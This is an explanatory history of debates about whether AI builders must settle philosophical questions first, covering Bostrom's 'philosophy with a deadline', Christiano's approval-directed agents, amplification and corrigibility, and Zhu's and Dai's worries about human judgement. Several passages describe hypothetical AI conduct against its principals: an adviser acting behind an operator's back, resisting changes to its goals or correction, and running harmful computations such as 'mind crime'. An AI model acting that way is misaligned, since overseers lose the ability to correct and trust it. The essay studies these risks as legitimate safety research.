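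Dai thought the question mattered immediately. Nearly every proposed safeguard would at least double the resources a careful team needed, while careless teams went ahead without it. Judging by past attempts to solve philosophical problems, a team was very unlikely to have complete and correct answers to a wide range of them. In *Outside View(s) and MIRI's FAI Endgame* (2013), Dai had asked what a team could know about itself that would outweigh that record. If no team could become confident in its philosophy quickly, he argued, then research that also brought powerful AI closer might do more harm than good.

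Muehlhauser said he had always assumed that the work was extremely hard and would need far more thorough scrutiny of philosophical arguments than university departments provide. He asked whether Dai wouldn't prefer an AI with 120 points of safety effort to one with 40. Dai was not sure. An indifferent AI might fill the universe with paperclips, but an AI with an almost correct goal could be worse, because a goal that values suffering is close, in the space of possible designs, to one that values happiness. Muehlhauser agreed that this deserved more analysis, and doubted that even Yudkowsky would go ahead if evidence mounted that such an outcome was fairly likely.

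Dai was less worried about Yudkowsky than about the many researchers MIRI was drawing into the field, and asked how anyone would get them all to stop. He also complained that the institute's strategic thinking was mostly in the heads of a few people. Muehlhauser said he had tried many times to get it written down. This weakens MIRI's answer considerably, because although a small group can reasonably say it will notice if the plan goes wrong, outsiders can't check this without seeing the reasoning. Donors had similar doubts. In Open Philanthropy's transcript of an October 2013 conversation about MIRI's strategy, Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, asked whether MIRI should think mainly about building its own Friendly AI or about producing research for everyone to use.

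### Philosophy with a deadline

Bostrom, who directed the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford, brought these ideas to a much larger public with his book *Superintelligence* (2014). The New Yorker's *The Philosopher of Doomsday* credited the book with applying the rigour of analytic philosophy to a messy collection of ideas from the margins of academic thought. A section of the book's last chapter, "Philosophy with a deadline", opens with a colleague's joke that a Fields Medal, the highest honour in mathematics, shows that the winner was capable of accomplishing something important and that he didn't.

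Bostrom argues that a discovery makes information arrive earlier, so its value is the value of having the answer sooner, which may be much less than the value of the answer itself. Suppose a philosopher could settle a question in 2030 that a superintelligent AI would otherwise settle in 2060. If nobody needs the answer before 2060, having it early only satisfies people's curiosity for thirty years. But if someone has to make a permanent decision in 2040 that depends on it, having it early is worth almost as much as the answer itself.

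He had made a related suggestion in *Three Ways to Advance Science* (Bostrom 2008), where he praised scientific advances that speed up science itself. In the book he applies this idea to philosophy. He argues that superintelligence, or even moderately enhanced human intelligence, would answer fundamental questions better than today's thinkers. So the fastest way to make progress in philosophy may be to stop doing most of it for a while, leave it to "our hopefully more competent successors", and work on making sure we have them.

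People can therefore cite the phrase for opposite purposes, either to urge philosophers to put aside questions about the fundamental nature of reality or to urge them to work faster on what goal to give an AI. Bostrom adds in a footnote that he does not want everyone to abandon pure mathematics and philosophy. He suggests only that some of the best minds might move to problems where a slightly earlier solution matters.

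Häggström (2014), in *Superintelligence odds and ends V*, found this "wise and balanced", although he is a mathematician himself. He considered the objection that the value of mathematics lies in people working it out, and rejected it as arbitrary. The objection is stronger for ethics, because people may want to understand a moral conclusion before they live by it. He also noticed an oddity in Bostrom's measure when two groups announced proofs of the same conjecture on the same day. Each paper on its own counts as worthless, because the other group would have supplied the proof just as early, yet the two together may have saved ten years.

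In the comments under Häggström's post, a reader called Bo asked how anyone could know when a result will be needed. He gave the example of the early Google search engine, which relied on a theorem about matrices that was then about a century old. He wrote that it would not have mattered if mathematicians had proved the theorem fifty years later, but a delay of two hundred years would have mattered. Häggström replied that people have to set priorities under uncertainty anyway, as they do with every other decision.

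### Leaving the answers to the AI

Postponement is only possible if someone can build a superintelligence without the answers, and Bostrom relies on indirect normativity for this. One procedure he considers is Coherent Extrapolated Volition. Another is to tell the AI to do whatever is morally right and rely on its superior intelligence to work out what that is. He also considers a compromise, in which the AI carries out humanity's extrapolated wishes as long as they are morally permissible.

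These differ in where the philosophy comes from. Extrapolated volition gets it from people, as in Dai's black-box design. An AI told to do what is right has to be able to do moral philosophy itself, so either someone has programmed the ability or it comes with general intelligence. Bostrom says that a superintelligence would outperform today's thinkers on fundamental questions, which suggests that he expected the ability to come with intelligence. In *Three Approaches*, Dai also mentioned that being philosophical might be "a natural attractor for any superintelligence", but saw no way to be confident of this ahead of time.

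Most of their disagreement is about whether intelligence brings good philosophy with it. If it does, the urgent task is to keep control of the AI while it becomes intelligent, and metaphilosophy can wait along with metaphysics. If it does not, nobody can tell whether the successors are competent at philosophy without knowing what that competence is, so metaphilosophy is one of the questions with a deadline.

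Bostrom accepts that the builders still have to choose the AI's decision theory and its way of forming beliefs. He thinks these need not be perfect if the AI starts close enough to the truth to recognise and correct its own mistakes. This makes the deadline easier to meet, but the builders must judge which mistakes an AI could correct.

### Sorting four questions

Bostrom's advice requires people to sort philosophical questions by urgency. A question can wait if nobody has to act on the answer before better thinkers arrive, or if those thinkers could undo whatever people did in the meantime.

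Personal identity looks like a question that can wait. People make plans and keep promises without a theory of what makes someone the same person over time, or of whether an exact copy of you would be you. But suppose engineers learn to scan a brain into a computer by a method that destroys it. The scan kills you unless the copy is you, and anyone who tried it before philosophers knew the answer could not undo it. A plan that combines everyone's wishes also needs a rule for counting people, or someone could outvote the rest by making a million copies of himself. A government could forbid the scans and give each set of copies a single vote. This would postpone most of the question but provisionally answer part of it.

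An AI cannot learn from evidence without a prior, so its builders have to choose one. They can put off getting it exactly right only if the AI, or the people in charge of it, could repair a bad choice. Dai and Yudkowsky's 2010 argument about the halting oracle bears on whether such a repair is possible. Following Bostrom's advice, a builder who agreed with Yudkowsky would leave the gap in the universal prior for later, while one who agreed with Dai would want to settle the matter before switching the AI on.

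The moral status of digital minds becomes urgent once someone can create such minds cheaply. A commenter on *Three Approaches* imagined an overseer who is unsure whether negative feedback harms an AI that learns from it. The overseer's AI would have to avoid building many such learners, and less scrupulous rivals would get ahead. The reply was that if the most efficient method is wrong, people must either accept doing wrong or find a social solution, however they control AI. That seems right, but people are unlikely to agree on a ban unless they have some idea whether the method is wrong. Leaving the question to a superintelligence is also dangerous. Bostrom warns elsewhere in the book about "mind crime", in which an AI creates, mistreats and destroys conscious simulations inside its own computations. An AI that simulated people in detail to find out what they would say about digital minds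 might be committing mind crime.

Infinite ethics seems the easiest to postpone, but it could affect how an AI acts. If the universe contains infinitely many happy and unhappy people, making one more person happy leaves the totals unchanged, because infinity plus one is still infinity. A theory that ranks actions by total good therefore sees no difference between feeding people and starving them. People ignore this, but an AI that maximises expected value might take it seriously even if it thought an infinite universe very unlikely, because one billionth of infinity is also infinite. Its builders would need a stopgap, such as telling it to count only the effects it can cause. But an infinite universe may contain infinitely many exact copies of the AI that reach the same decision. Under a decision theory like Dai's, the AI should choose as if it were choosing for all of them, so someone who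 finds that theory plausible would not think the stopgap safe.

In *Superintelligence 29*, the last session of an online reading group on the book, Grace (2015) asked readers whether they agreed with Bostrom about postponing questions that are not urgent. One reader disagreed completely, writing that the hardest questions in *Superintelligence* are about what "value" even means and that philosophy is the field that has fallen behind. He thought a world dictator who wanted to reduce the risk of human extinction should slow down all of science and wait for philosophy to catch up.

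## 2012 to 2018: Paul Christiano's case for leaving philosophy until later

From 2012 to 2018, Paul Christiano tried to work out how people could leave philosophy until after they had built AI. He accepted that the hard questions exist and that people may be far from answering them, but doubted that AI's designers had to answer them first. He revised his plan several times, and most of the revisions left the designers with less philosophy to do.

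### A goal that an imaginary person finishes writing

In *A formalization of indirect normativity*, Christiano (2012) tried to state one form of Bostrom's indirect normativity precisely. The procedure starts with a mathematical description of one person's mind. The designers might get this by recording how the person's brain responds to many inputs and then finding the simplest programs that respond the same way. They also define an imaginary place where this person has an immensely powerful computer and unlimited time. At the end the person writes down a utility function, a rule that gives every possible future a score. The AI's goal is to bring about a future that scores highly under whatever rule the person would write.

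Nobody ever has to carry out the procedure, so the philosophy is done only hypothetically, by the imaginary person in the definition. A bet on a very distant digit of pi has a right answer even though nobody has calculated it, and the AI could likewise make sensible guesses about the rule. Long before it knew what the person would conclude about insects, it could be fairly sure that they would not want everyone dead.

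Christiano claimed only that this was, as far as he knew, the first precise goal to be "not terrible", meaning that it would not obviously lead to terrible consequences if an AI pursued it without any restrictions. He did not think it solved the problem of controlling AI. One later commenter preferred it to a rival design because it depended on fewer positions in metaethics, the study of what moral claims are about and whether any of them are true. The person has time to look for moral facts if there are any, and can work out what they themselves care about if there are none.

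The designers still have to choose the person and the imaginary surroundings, and the search for the simplest matching program needs a prior much like the one Dai and Yudkowsky had argued about. They also have to hope that someone who thinks alone for what might be thousands of years stays sane. Christiano later wrote that definitions of this kind would probably turn out to be acceptable, but that he had mostly stopped working on them because they no longer seemed directly useful.

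### Judging actions instead of futures

One reason to look for another approach was that the 2012 design requires a score for every possible future, so whoever supplies the scores must be able, at least in principle, to evaluate the whole future of the universe. Christiano thought this was probably excessive for the kinds of AI people would actually build.

Most thinking about AI safety, he noted in *Approval directed agents* (2014), was about machines that pursue goals. If w stands for a way the world might go and U for a utility function, a machine of this kind chooses the action a that maximises

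E[U(w) | a],

the average score of the worlds that might follow from a. Christiano's alternative was a machine that chooses the action that maximises

E[V(a)],

where V(a) is how good the operator would judge the action itself to be, on reflection. The machine still has to predict things, but what it predicts is a person's verdict on its next step.

If the minister's adviser pursues a goal, someone has to give it a number for how much a beetle's suffering counts. Any mistake in that number will affect every plan it makes, and it will have a reason to stop her from changing the number later. An approval-directed adviser has no such number and instead asks how she would rate each thing it could do now. She would give a poor rating to licensing the farms behind her back, and a good one to setting out the evidence and waiting for her decision. The minister therefore does the philosophy herself,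 one decision at a time and at her own speed.

Christiano returned to the design about a year later in *Abstract approval-direction*, and said one advantage was that it might avoid philosophical problems that researchers had spent a lot of time on. One example is decision theory, which Dai feared an AI might get permanently wrong. In *Indirect decision theory*, Christiano considered whether people could leave decision theory to the AI as well. The best reason he found for studying it now was that maximising expected utility might be a useful way to hold together a system with many parts, and he couldn't tell whether maximising expected approval would work as well. He still thought the case for studying it was "weaker and more subtle than is often assumed", and he wasn't convinced that people couldn't delegate it.

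Dai thought that before switching on an AI, a team should be confident that the AI could repair a mistake in decision theory. Christiano instead wanted a reason to believe that it could not. Neither had much evidence, so a lot depended on who had the burden of proof.

A great deal also depends on what "on reflection" means. If the minister reflects for five minutes, she may give a high rating to an elegant essay with a subtle mistake in it, but if she reflects for a thousand years, the adviser again has to predict the imaginary person from the 2012 proposal. Christiano acknowledged that a formal version of V would need formal definitions of both the operator and reflection. He also asked whether people could really use AI assistants to understand everything their AI systems understand, which he regarded as a central question. In defence, he argued that designs that pursue goals face equally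 serious problems.

### Building up the overseer in steps

Christiano developed iterated amplification from about 2016 as a way for a person to judge an AI cleverer than themselves. At each stage, the person needs to be only slightly more capable than the AI, and achieves this by using earlier versions of it.

It begins with a weak AI that a person can easily supervise. The person splits a hard question into parts, gives them to several copies of the AI and combines their answers. The team is slower than one AI but gives better answers. The designers then train a new AI to produce the team's answers by itself. The person takes harder questions to several copies of the new AI, and the designers train another AI on the results. They repeat this as often as they can, hoping that an AI that was trying to help at one stage will still be trying to help at the next.

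In the first round, the minister might ask her assistants to summarise the evidence about insect nerves and to list the main theories of moral status. After many rounds, she could ask a single assistant which theories survive their best-known objections, because earlier teams had already dealt with questions of that size.

Christiano calls the ideal limit of this process HCH, which stands for "humans consulting HCH". A person answers a question with the help of a machine, which answers as the person would with the help of the same kind of machine, and so on without end. HCH is like a huge tree of copies of the person, each thinking briefly about a small part of the question. These imitated people do the philosophy in small pieces while the AI is still becoming more capable.

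It is unclear whether philosophy can be split into small pieces, since some arguments may need one mind to hold all the parts together for years. Christiano was moderately hopeful, and in 2018 he described research on splitting up thought as a reasonable way to make AI relatively better at philosophy. He thought much the same of research on debate, in which AI systems argue opposing sides.

Dai also worried that the person at the top of the tree might not understand why the system is supposed to be deferential. They might ask it for a good approximation of the user's utility function, and then ask which action would score highest under that function. Those two reasonable-sounding questions would turn a careful assistant back into a machine that pursues a guess about someone's values. So the system is no wiser than the people it imitates, at least about which questions to ask.

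### Technology outpacing philosophy

Christiano gave his most direct reply to Dai in September 2016, in the comments under a post about something else. The post, *(C)IRL is not solely a learning process* (Armstrong, 2016), discussed inverse reinforcement learning, in which an AI infers what people want from what they do. It also discussed a newer, cooperative version, in which the AI and a person work together on the person's goal, which only the person knows at the start. Stuart Armstrong, a researcher at Bostrom's institute, thought both were good ideas but that neither had a proper model of a human.

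If the AI assumes that people always act rationally, for example, and someone asks for more heroin after having it forced on them, the AI will conclude that this person likes heroin, at least when someone forces it on them. Armstrong worried that an AI would use this sort of error to push people towards preferences that are easy to satisfy. A commenter called jessicata replied that in the usual design a person's preferences are a fixed fact that the AI cannot change. If the AI thinks there is a 40% chance that someone likes heroin, and that heroin is worth 5 points to them if they do and −5 if they don't, then giving it to them is worth 0.4 × 5 − 0.6 × 5 = −1 on average, so the AI won't do it.

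That seems to answer the worry about manipulation, but jessicata also pointed out a deeper difficulty. A person who likes apples and a person who dislikes them but irrationally acts as if they liked them may behave in the same way. An AI can't tell them apart by observation alone, so someone has to supply a theory of what counts as a mistake. Christiano himself doubted that anyone could build an adequate model of this kind. In *Learn policies or goals?*, he wrote that he did not expect to find the right answer to such questions soon, if there was one, and that being able to leave parts of the problem to a clever AI might significantly improve people's prospects.

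An AI that learned everything correctly would still face questions that people have not settled, such as which population ethics to use or what to do when people's stated preferences conflict with their behaviour. Armstrong concluded that the AI would have to do moral philosophy as a human would, and do it well, even though no one could define what that means.

Dai commented that he had rarely seen anyone outside MIRI, LessWrong and Bostrom's institute discuss this part of the problem. He mentioned an alternative, a system of people and AIs that somehow preserves humanity's ability to eventually discover its values, but didn't think it would be any easier. IAFF-User-180, an anonymous researcher who had worked a little on inverse reinforcement learning, replied that many in the field had something like this in mind. They wanted AI to learn people's short-term preferences and help with nearly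 every task, including deciding when to keep options open. The researcher didn't think many people regarded moral philosophy as a separate activity that AI would help with less, but admitted that nobody understood this sort of bootstrapping very well.

This worried Dai. He argued from past experience that computers help earliest and most with activities people understand best in computational or mathematical terms, such as scientific calculation, finding proofs and playing chess. People understand their own moral reasoning far less well, so he expected moral philosophy to be one of the last activities to benefit. A plan built on people plus AI assistants would depend on people who do not know what their values are or how to find out. Some of them, perhaps most of the world's population, would wrongly think they knew.

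Christiano's reply has four steps.

1. People do not have to lock in answers to philosophical questions when they build AI.
2. What remains is the cost of the mistakes that people make in the meantime because they lack the answers.
3. That cost is modest over the next "subjective century".
4. People should therefore treat metaphilosophy and AI control as separate problems, and worry about the first should not much reduce his enthusiasm for working on the second.

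The first step responds to the view, common in earlier discussions, that an AI's builders must settle a wide range of questions before they switch it on. The builders of Dai's Normative AI would have to do so, but an approval-directed assistant never needs a finished theory of value. For the second step, Christiano gave examples of decisions that people might be unable to postpone, such as how to weigh haste against the risk of extinction, what to do if physics turns out to be strange, and how to bargain effectively. A government that misjudges the first might rush a dangerous technology, and one that bargains badly might sign away something it can't get back.

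The third step relies on subjective time, which is time as the thinkers experience it. If software minds thought a hundred times as fast as people, they would experience a century in one calendar year. Christiano claimed that during a subjective century of thinking and change, however quickly it passed, people would lose only a modest amount through philosophical mistakes. He called this his "current tentative view". He also believed that Dai overestimated how unevenly AI would speed things up, though he was not very sure of that either, and said he might become more enthusiastic about research on metaphilosophy if he changed his mind.

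Vladimir Nesov, another commenter, agreed that an AI would have to take philosophical difficulties into account, but thought people would very likely need far too long to formulate them beforehand. He suggested that an AI's values could instead refer to what uploaded people (people running as computer simulations) would eventually conclude, much as in Christiano's 2012 design. The investigation could then take place inside the AI's values, after someone had built the AI. Nesov thought the urgent job was to work out what kind of thing an AI's values are, in enough generality that they could represent the results of unforeseen philosophical progress. That job is itself partly philosophical, so people would still have to do some philosophy before building the AI.

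Christiano also cautiously reported a conversation with Stuart Russell, a computer scientist who worked on the cooperative design. He understood Russell to think that people have preferences about how to deliberate on moral questions, and that an AI should learn to deliberate in ways they endorse and then do it. Christiano found this very reasonable. The AI would do more of the philosophical work than an approval-directed assistant would, but people would control the method.

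Dai ended by saying that he had mainly worried about researchers who thought that people have well-defined values and depart from them in predictable ways, or who gave policymakers that impression by not mentioning the difficulties. He did not want to dampen Christiano's enthusiasm, and knew of no other approach that would be a better use of Christiano's time. Dai thus conceded much of the fourth step, at least as advice to Christiano, but he did not concede that mistakes would do only modest harm.

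### Keeping people in charge

The claim that nobody has to lock anything in when they build an AI fails if the AI resists correction, because its builders will then have locked in its values, whether they meant to or not. In *Corrigibility* (2017), Christiano argued that willingness to be corrected might be fairly easy to get. An AI that cares about what its operators want will see that they want to be able to correct it, and will help them do so. If its disposition is slightly wrong, it will still help them find and fix the fault. He therefore expected small errors to shrink over time, so the designers would need only a roughly right starting point.

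Under this plan, the people who remain in charge do the philosophy after the AI exists, with its help, whenever they choose to. The plan therefore depends on what those people choose, whereas the 2012 design relied on one imaginary person for the answers. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher who largely agreed with Christiano, wrote in 2018 that an AI trying to help its operators would probably help them solve metaphilosophy if they agreed that it needed solving. If they did not agree, he was very pessimistic that the AI would realise it ought to help and do so.

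In the second case, Shah hoped that society would become cautious about big irreversible steps. Dai asked why the same hope did not make it less urgent to give AI good motives, since people could also agree to delay AI until they knew how. Shah answered that it is easier to agree on rules for something new than to interfere with something already under way, and that people accept restrictions on their future selves more readily than on their present ones. Dai asked which realistic global agreement Shah had in mind. Dai's objection has some force, because people who can coordinate well enough to postpone space settlement could probably have coordinated on AI too.

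In the same discussion, Dai pointed out a more basic difficulty, which is that whether an action is reversible depends on what one values. Revoking a farm licence undoes the decision to grant it only if the dead beetles do not matter. An assistant that avoids irreversible actions without asking the minister therefore needs some view about whether the beetles matter.

### What the word "alignment" leaves out

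*Clarifying "AI Alignment"* (2018) introduced terms for separating the two problems. Christiano had previously called his subject "the AI control problem", following Bostrom, and had used "alignment" to mean building AI that shares human values, including clarifying those values. Some people disliked the word "control". He switched to "AI alignment" in 2017 after Rob Bensinger of MIRI suggested it in an email discussion.

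Christiano and Dai had been arguing about whether an AI that fails to notice that mind crime is wrong is therefore misaligned. Christiano considered this failure a moral error, unlike secretly plotting to kill everyone. After they discussed it privately, he wrote the post to make the distinction clear.

Christiano thought the problems his definition of alignment leaves out were less urgent, and he expected them to need quite different techniques. In a comment that many readers praised, Shah said the definition divides up the work better. Researchers could first define the behaviour they want and then build a system that produces it, but this requires a correct definition of everything valuable. Or they could first build an AI that is trying to help and then make it competent. Shah preferred the second division because an AI that is trying to help may make mistakes but is much less likely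 to cause human extinction.

Dai agreed with most of this, but objected that the division moved problems he considered crucial out of "alignment" and into "competence", where they look less important. These included helping people understand their own values and protecting them from manipulation by other AIs. He also worried that the word "alignment" was ambiguous. Arbital, an online encyclopedia with many articles on AI safety, defined it as the whole problem of developing advanced AI "such that running them produces good outcomes in the real world". Someone who knew that definition might read that a researcher was cautiously optimistic about Christiano's work on alignment, and conclude that the whole problem was easier than the researcher believed.

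Christiano accepted part of the criticism. He wrote that nobody should use a definition to settle research priorities by implication, and that he should not have justified his choice of words by saying the other problems were less urgent. He said alignment was not obviously a higher priority than those problems, although he still thought it contained the most urgent part.

Dai and Christiano also came close to agreeing about how many people should work on the problem. Dai estimated that about twenty people worked full time on giving AI good motives, and knew of nobody working full time on value corruption, the danger that people's values change in ways they would reject on competent reflection. Christiano thought work on value corruption was perhaps ten times less effective than work on motives. Dai answered that even a problem a tenth as large should have about a tenth as many people, which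 would be at least two. Christiano said this was roughly right. Both therefore thought the field was neglecting value corruption, and they disagreed mainly about how much.

A harder disagreement concerned the word "wants". Dai thought that if an operator was mistaken about what is good and asked for something harmful, an AI that provided it would count as aligned under Christiano's definition but not under MIRI's. Christiano replied that by "wants" he had always meant some idealised version of a person's wishes, and that adding "truly" only gave the word more emphasis. Dai objected that almost everyone uses "wants" to mean what people currently think they want.

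Dai gave the example of a user who asks an AI to help them find their true values by some method. If there are no moral facts, the AI can only check whether the user really wants to use that method. If moral facts exist, an AI that understands ethics well might predict that the method will lead the user to the wrong values, and warn them. Christiano thought the two cases differed less than they seem to. Someone who believes in moral facts usually wants to end up believing the true ones, so an AI that serves the user's idealised wishes would warn them either way.

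That is a good answer, but the more idealised the wishes are, the more the AI has to know about which methods of reflection are good. The plan was to leave that kind of knowledge until later. Christiano conceded something similar in his post, where he counted working out the meaning of "what the operator wants" as part of the alignment problem. The definition leaves out most of moral philosophy, but keeps the question of what it is for someone to want something on reflection.

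Vanessa Kosoy, a mathematician who works on AI alignment, doubted that the definition was clear enough to be useful. She asked about an AI that infers people's wishes from their behaviour using false assumptions and ends up with an entirely wrong idea of what they want. The line between being wrong about someone's wishes and pursuing something unrelated to them is hard to draw.

Dai raised a similar case, in which a faithful imitation of a well-meaning person asks a superintelligent question-answering machine a careless question, and the machine starts doing something harmful in order to answer it. Shah first called this a failure of competence. Dai pointed out that the system as a whole is then no longer trying to help. Christiano considered the combined system not aligned in situations where the person would ask such questions. The case matters for leaving philosophy until later because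 a well-meaning person who does not know which questions are safe can cause the failure that the narrow definition of alignment was supposed to isolate.

Christiano eventually settled on "intent alignment" for his narrower meaning, but the broader use of "alignment" still lost ground. One of its defenders, who had wanted AI companies to remember that their duties go beyond making AI do what people want, later admitted to having apparently lost the argument.

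### What the case for waiting rests on

In the 2016 thread Christiano was much more confident of his conclusion, that the two problems are separate, than of his claim that philosophical mistakes would do little harm. This was reasonable, even though the claim was part of his argument, because the conclusion can mean two things. One is that people can usefully work on controlling AI without having solved philosophy, and the first step of the argument is enough to support that. Even if philosophical mistakes turned out to be extremely harmful, an AI that nobody could control would not help people avoid them.

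The conclusion can also mean that philosophy itself can wait. Only the third step supports this, and Christiano gave no calculation for it. Rates of loss that both sound small can lead to very different totals. If people lost 0.1% of the future's value in each subjective year through mistakes they could not undo, they would lose about 10% in a century. At 1% a year, they would lose about 63%. Nobody knows how to measure the real rate.

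Evidence of permanent decisions early in the century would weaken the third step most. Governments might agree on a final division of resources in space, companies might create huge numbers of digital minds before anyone had a defensible view of their moral status, or AI systems might negotiate treaties that no later generation could leave. Commercial or military competition would also matter. Even if the first step is correct and builders do not have to lock in answers, a builder in a race may do so anyway if an AI that keeps stopping to consult people is slower than one that doesn't.

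Dai's prediction about uneven progress also bears on the third step. Suppose AI speeds up engineering a hundredfold and philosophy only tenfold. After one year, engineers have made a century of progress and philosophers a decade, and people must decide what to do with the new technology using ideas that are ninety years behind it. If AI speeds up both equally, the gap is no worse than it would have been without AI. Bentham's Bulldog thinks it reasonably likely that people can get AI to do good philosophy, which would support Christiano's side. But philosophical answers are so hard to check that people might notice the gap only after acting on a mistake.

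## 2018: whether people helped by obedient AI would keep good judgement

Christiano's plan leaves the hard questions to the people in charge of the AI, so its results can only be as good as their judgement. In 2018 several critics set aside whether an AI would obey and asked what would happen to people who suddenly had an obedient and extremely powerful one.

### A button that makes one person all-powerful

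On 1 April 2018 Alex Zhu, who posts on LessWrong as zhukeepa, described an imaginary button. Whoever presses it names a person, who then becomes a quadrillion times more powerful. That person thinks much faster, is more intelligent and has enough resources to easily overpower the rest of the world. Zhu asked readers to try different names and see which felt safe.

He thought that some choices would be catastrophic, and found this surprising because every candidate has a human genome, grew up in a human society and almost certainly cares about humanity's future. If giving one of them this much power could still end in disaster, then having human values is not enough to make a powerful agent safe. That applies to an AI that has learned human values perfectly, and also to a person whose AI does whatever they ask, since that person is in much the same position as the one Zhu's button empowers.

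Zhu feared that the person would fall into an "epistemic pit", a badly wrong conclusion that takes an enormous or even infinite time to escape. Humanity has not obviously fallen into one, but he thought this was because no single ideology has ever dominated the world. For example, a minister who is sure that insects feel nothing has to deal with scientists, opposition parties and eventually a successor, any of whom may disagree. If she were a quadrillion times more powerful, she would have little reason to listen to them. Zhu also feared that the person would do something catastrophic and irreversible, perhaps without knowing it. His examples included genocide and building a superintelligence without appreciating the danger.

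He called the ability to avoid both failures "metaphilosophical competence", which includes caution and ordinary good reasoning as well as philosophical competence. He guessed that fewer than 100 living people had enough of it to be more likely than not to avoid an irreversible catastrophe, and said he might come to think that the number was below ten, or zero. He held this estimate weakly, but suspected that differences over the number explained a lot of disagreement about AI. People who think that huge numbers have this competence can be optimistic about training AI systems to learn from humans, while people who think that almost nobody has it will want to understand good reasoning much better first.

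The most persistent critic in the comments asked Zhu to compare the empowered person with the world as it is. If people make philosophical progress today, the critic argued, something must explain it. Perhaps most people can't produce good new ideas but can recognise them, or better ideas win out in competition, or each generation grows up with fewer prejudices than the last. An empowered person who believed any of these explanations could act on it, for example by creating many people to generate ideas, letting ideas compete, or passing power to a new generation. The critic guessed that more than 10% of people would do something like this, and that more than 1%, or 76 million people, would let the world go on deliberating as it does now while preventing obvious disasters such as nuclear war.

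Zhu conceded that the 100th-best person would probably do better than the status quo, which he was also pessimistic about. He expected the 1,000th-best to lead to an epistemic pit. For example, he thought it more likely than not that the whole world would stay religious forever if a religious leader received this power. The critic asked why people today could solve a problem that a superintelligent person could not. Zhu answered that he wouldn't trust someone to make enough progress unless they started from a strong enough base.

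The critic's question is a good one if the person is ignorant, because an ignorant person with unlimited time can learn. It is weaker if the person sees no need to learn, and neither writer had evidence of how common such people are. Another commenter pointed out that even if many people would be safe, somebody would have to pick one of them, and judging who has a good enough starting point requires much of the competence in question.

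Other readers thought the answer depended on details. One asked whether the person would first hear a five-minute lecture on the dangers of lock-in, and whether the universe's control panel would give more prominence to an option to find out what they would think after more reflection than to an option to turn everything into their favourite thing. The reply was that five-minute lectures on the dangers of superintelligence had not achieved much so far. Another expected everyone to go mad from solitude. If their sanity were guaranteed, this commenter thought perhaps 90% of adults would be good at achieving their goals, though those goals might include a permanent authoritarian regime.

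This raised the question of how to tell a mistake from a difference in values. One commenter imagined a teenager who says he wants to kill everyone. If he wants to only because he believes the moon is made of green cheese, he has made a factual mistake. If he just wants to, it is unclear whether he misunderstands his own values or understands them perfectly. Someone might argue him out of it, but a clever enough arguer can persuade people of all sorts of things. Another commenter asked how anybody could recognise an epistemic pit from inside, noting that a person who argued against slavery in 1600 would have seemed wrong to most listeners. Others objected that slavery was a moral error rather than a factual one, or that the two are hard to separate in humans. For Zhu's purposes the distinction may not matter much, since the empowered person would do the same harm either way.

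### Why admitting incompetence may not be enough

A cautious person might say they would use their new power to become wiser before doing anything else with it. Zhu thought that someone who was not yet competent might be safe if they were competent enough to work out exactly what good philosophical judgement is, and then hand over to a successor that provably had it.

He wasn't sure that the plan made sense. It might work if the process took a few seconds, but if it took years, the person would have to survive in the meantime. Zhu imagined someone who has just realised that metaphilosophy is important when a nuclear war threatens and artificial viruses start to spread. Powerful AI looks like the only way out, but the first AI isn't strong enough, so the person makes it stronger before working out whether that is safe. Each step is a reasonable response to an emergency, but the last is the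 sort of irreversible act that the person had meant to avoid.

Zhu pointed out that an AI could have the same problem. A superintelligence that wants only paperclips would also want its more powerful successor to avoid epistemic pits and irreversible mistakes, but it might realise this only after it had built a successor that didn't want paperclips.

This is a serious difficulty for deferral, because Christiano also relied on people being able to postpone the hard questions while AI kept them safe. Zhu's emergency suggests that people may have to face those questions before they are safe, if staying safe requires strengthening the AI. But the button story exaggerates the danger in one way, since it gives all the power to one person whom nobody else can stop. A government that uses AI advisers still has courts, rivals and voters, at least at first.

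### Defining an epistemic pit

In *My take on agent foundations* (2018), Zhu argued that MIRI's research on "agent foundations", the mathematical study of ideal reasoning and decision-making, was best understood as an attempt to define this kind of competence precisely. On this view, a precise definition would let researchers check whether a system had the property they wanted, even one built from something as hard to interpret as a neural network. Zhu disagreed with the many people who assumed that MIRI wanted to build an AI out of its theories, with one module for decisions and another for mathematical uncertainty.

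Zhu's example was logical induction, MIRI's theory of how to assign probabilities to mathematical statements that nobody has yet proved or refuted. It treats the probabilities as prices in a market where simple computer programs trade. If a statement costs 40 cents and pays a dollar if true, its probability is 40%. A reasoner satisfies the logical induction criterion if no program of a certain efficient kind can make unlimited profits by trading at the reasoner's prices while risking only a limited amount. Zhu thought this captured exactly what it means not to stay in an epistemic pit forever. A reasoner who makes the same mistake forever leaves a pattern in the prices that some trader could keep exploiting.

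The criterion adds clarity, but it does not cover the cases that worried Zhu most. It describes what happens in the limit, so a reasoner could satisfy it and still spend a million years in a pit. It also works best where someone eventually settles the bets. If mathematicians prove a theorem, the traders who bet on it will collect. No comparable event would settle a bet that insects matter morally, so a trader who bet correctly might never be paid.

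A commenter also objected to Zhu's use of the word "metaphilosophy", saying that MIRI was doing philosophy, not metaphilosophy, when it worked on decision theory and logical uncertainty. The commenter thought MIRI could solve every problem on its agenda and still be unable to build an AI that was good at philosophy. Zhu agreed that he had been using the word for a mixture of rationality and philosophical competence, but argued that anyone with enough of one would have enough of the other. He compared philosophy to science with very little, very noisy data. The data are people's intuitions about what a concept should mean, and a theory such as utilitarianism is a hypothesis that fits many of those intuitions but not others.

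The commenter found this plausible but not convincing. Someone could discover an algorithm for philosophy but be too slow to run it, or know what it is rational to do but have no motive to do it, like a robot whose philosophy module is connected only to a loudspeaker. People also start with different intuitions, and having good ones seems to be a part of philosophical competence that rationality does not guarantee. That last objection is the hardest for Zhu to answer, because a religious leader and a utilitarian could each fit a theory perfectly to their own intuitions and never agree.

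### People as unsafe systems

Wei Dai took up the same concern in two short LessWrong posts on 13 and 16 December 2018. He argued that many AI safety problems probably have counterparts in humans, which he called human safety problems. In an earlier exchange he had suggested thinking of a human as a very badly designed AI, with tangled code, many security holes and no clear idea of its own goals, that had passed safety tests in only a narrow range of situations.

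Machine-learning systems extrapolate badly to unfamiliar cases and are vulnerable to adversarial examples, which are inputs deliberately altered to fool them. An image classifier that is right about thousands of ordinary photographs may confidently call a school bus an ostrich after tiny changes to the image. Dai saw no reason to think that human values would be free of such problems. He had once supposed that people had something like software bugs, which cause trouble in rare cases. The comparison with machine learning suggested to him that people judge sensibly only within a small region of possible situations, and badly outside it.

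Dai concluded that designers should not assume that humans are safe and then try to show that an AI trained by them is safe too. They should also ask whether their design makes human safety problems worse than another design would. He thought AI might also help, for instance by assisting moral and philosophical reflection, which he regarded as a safety mechanism built into humans.
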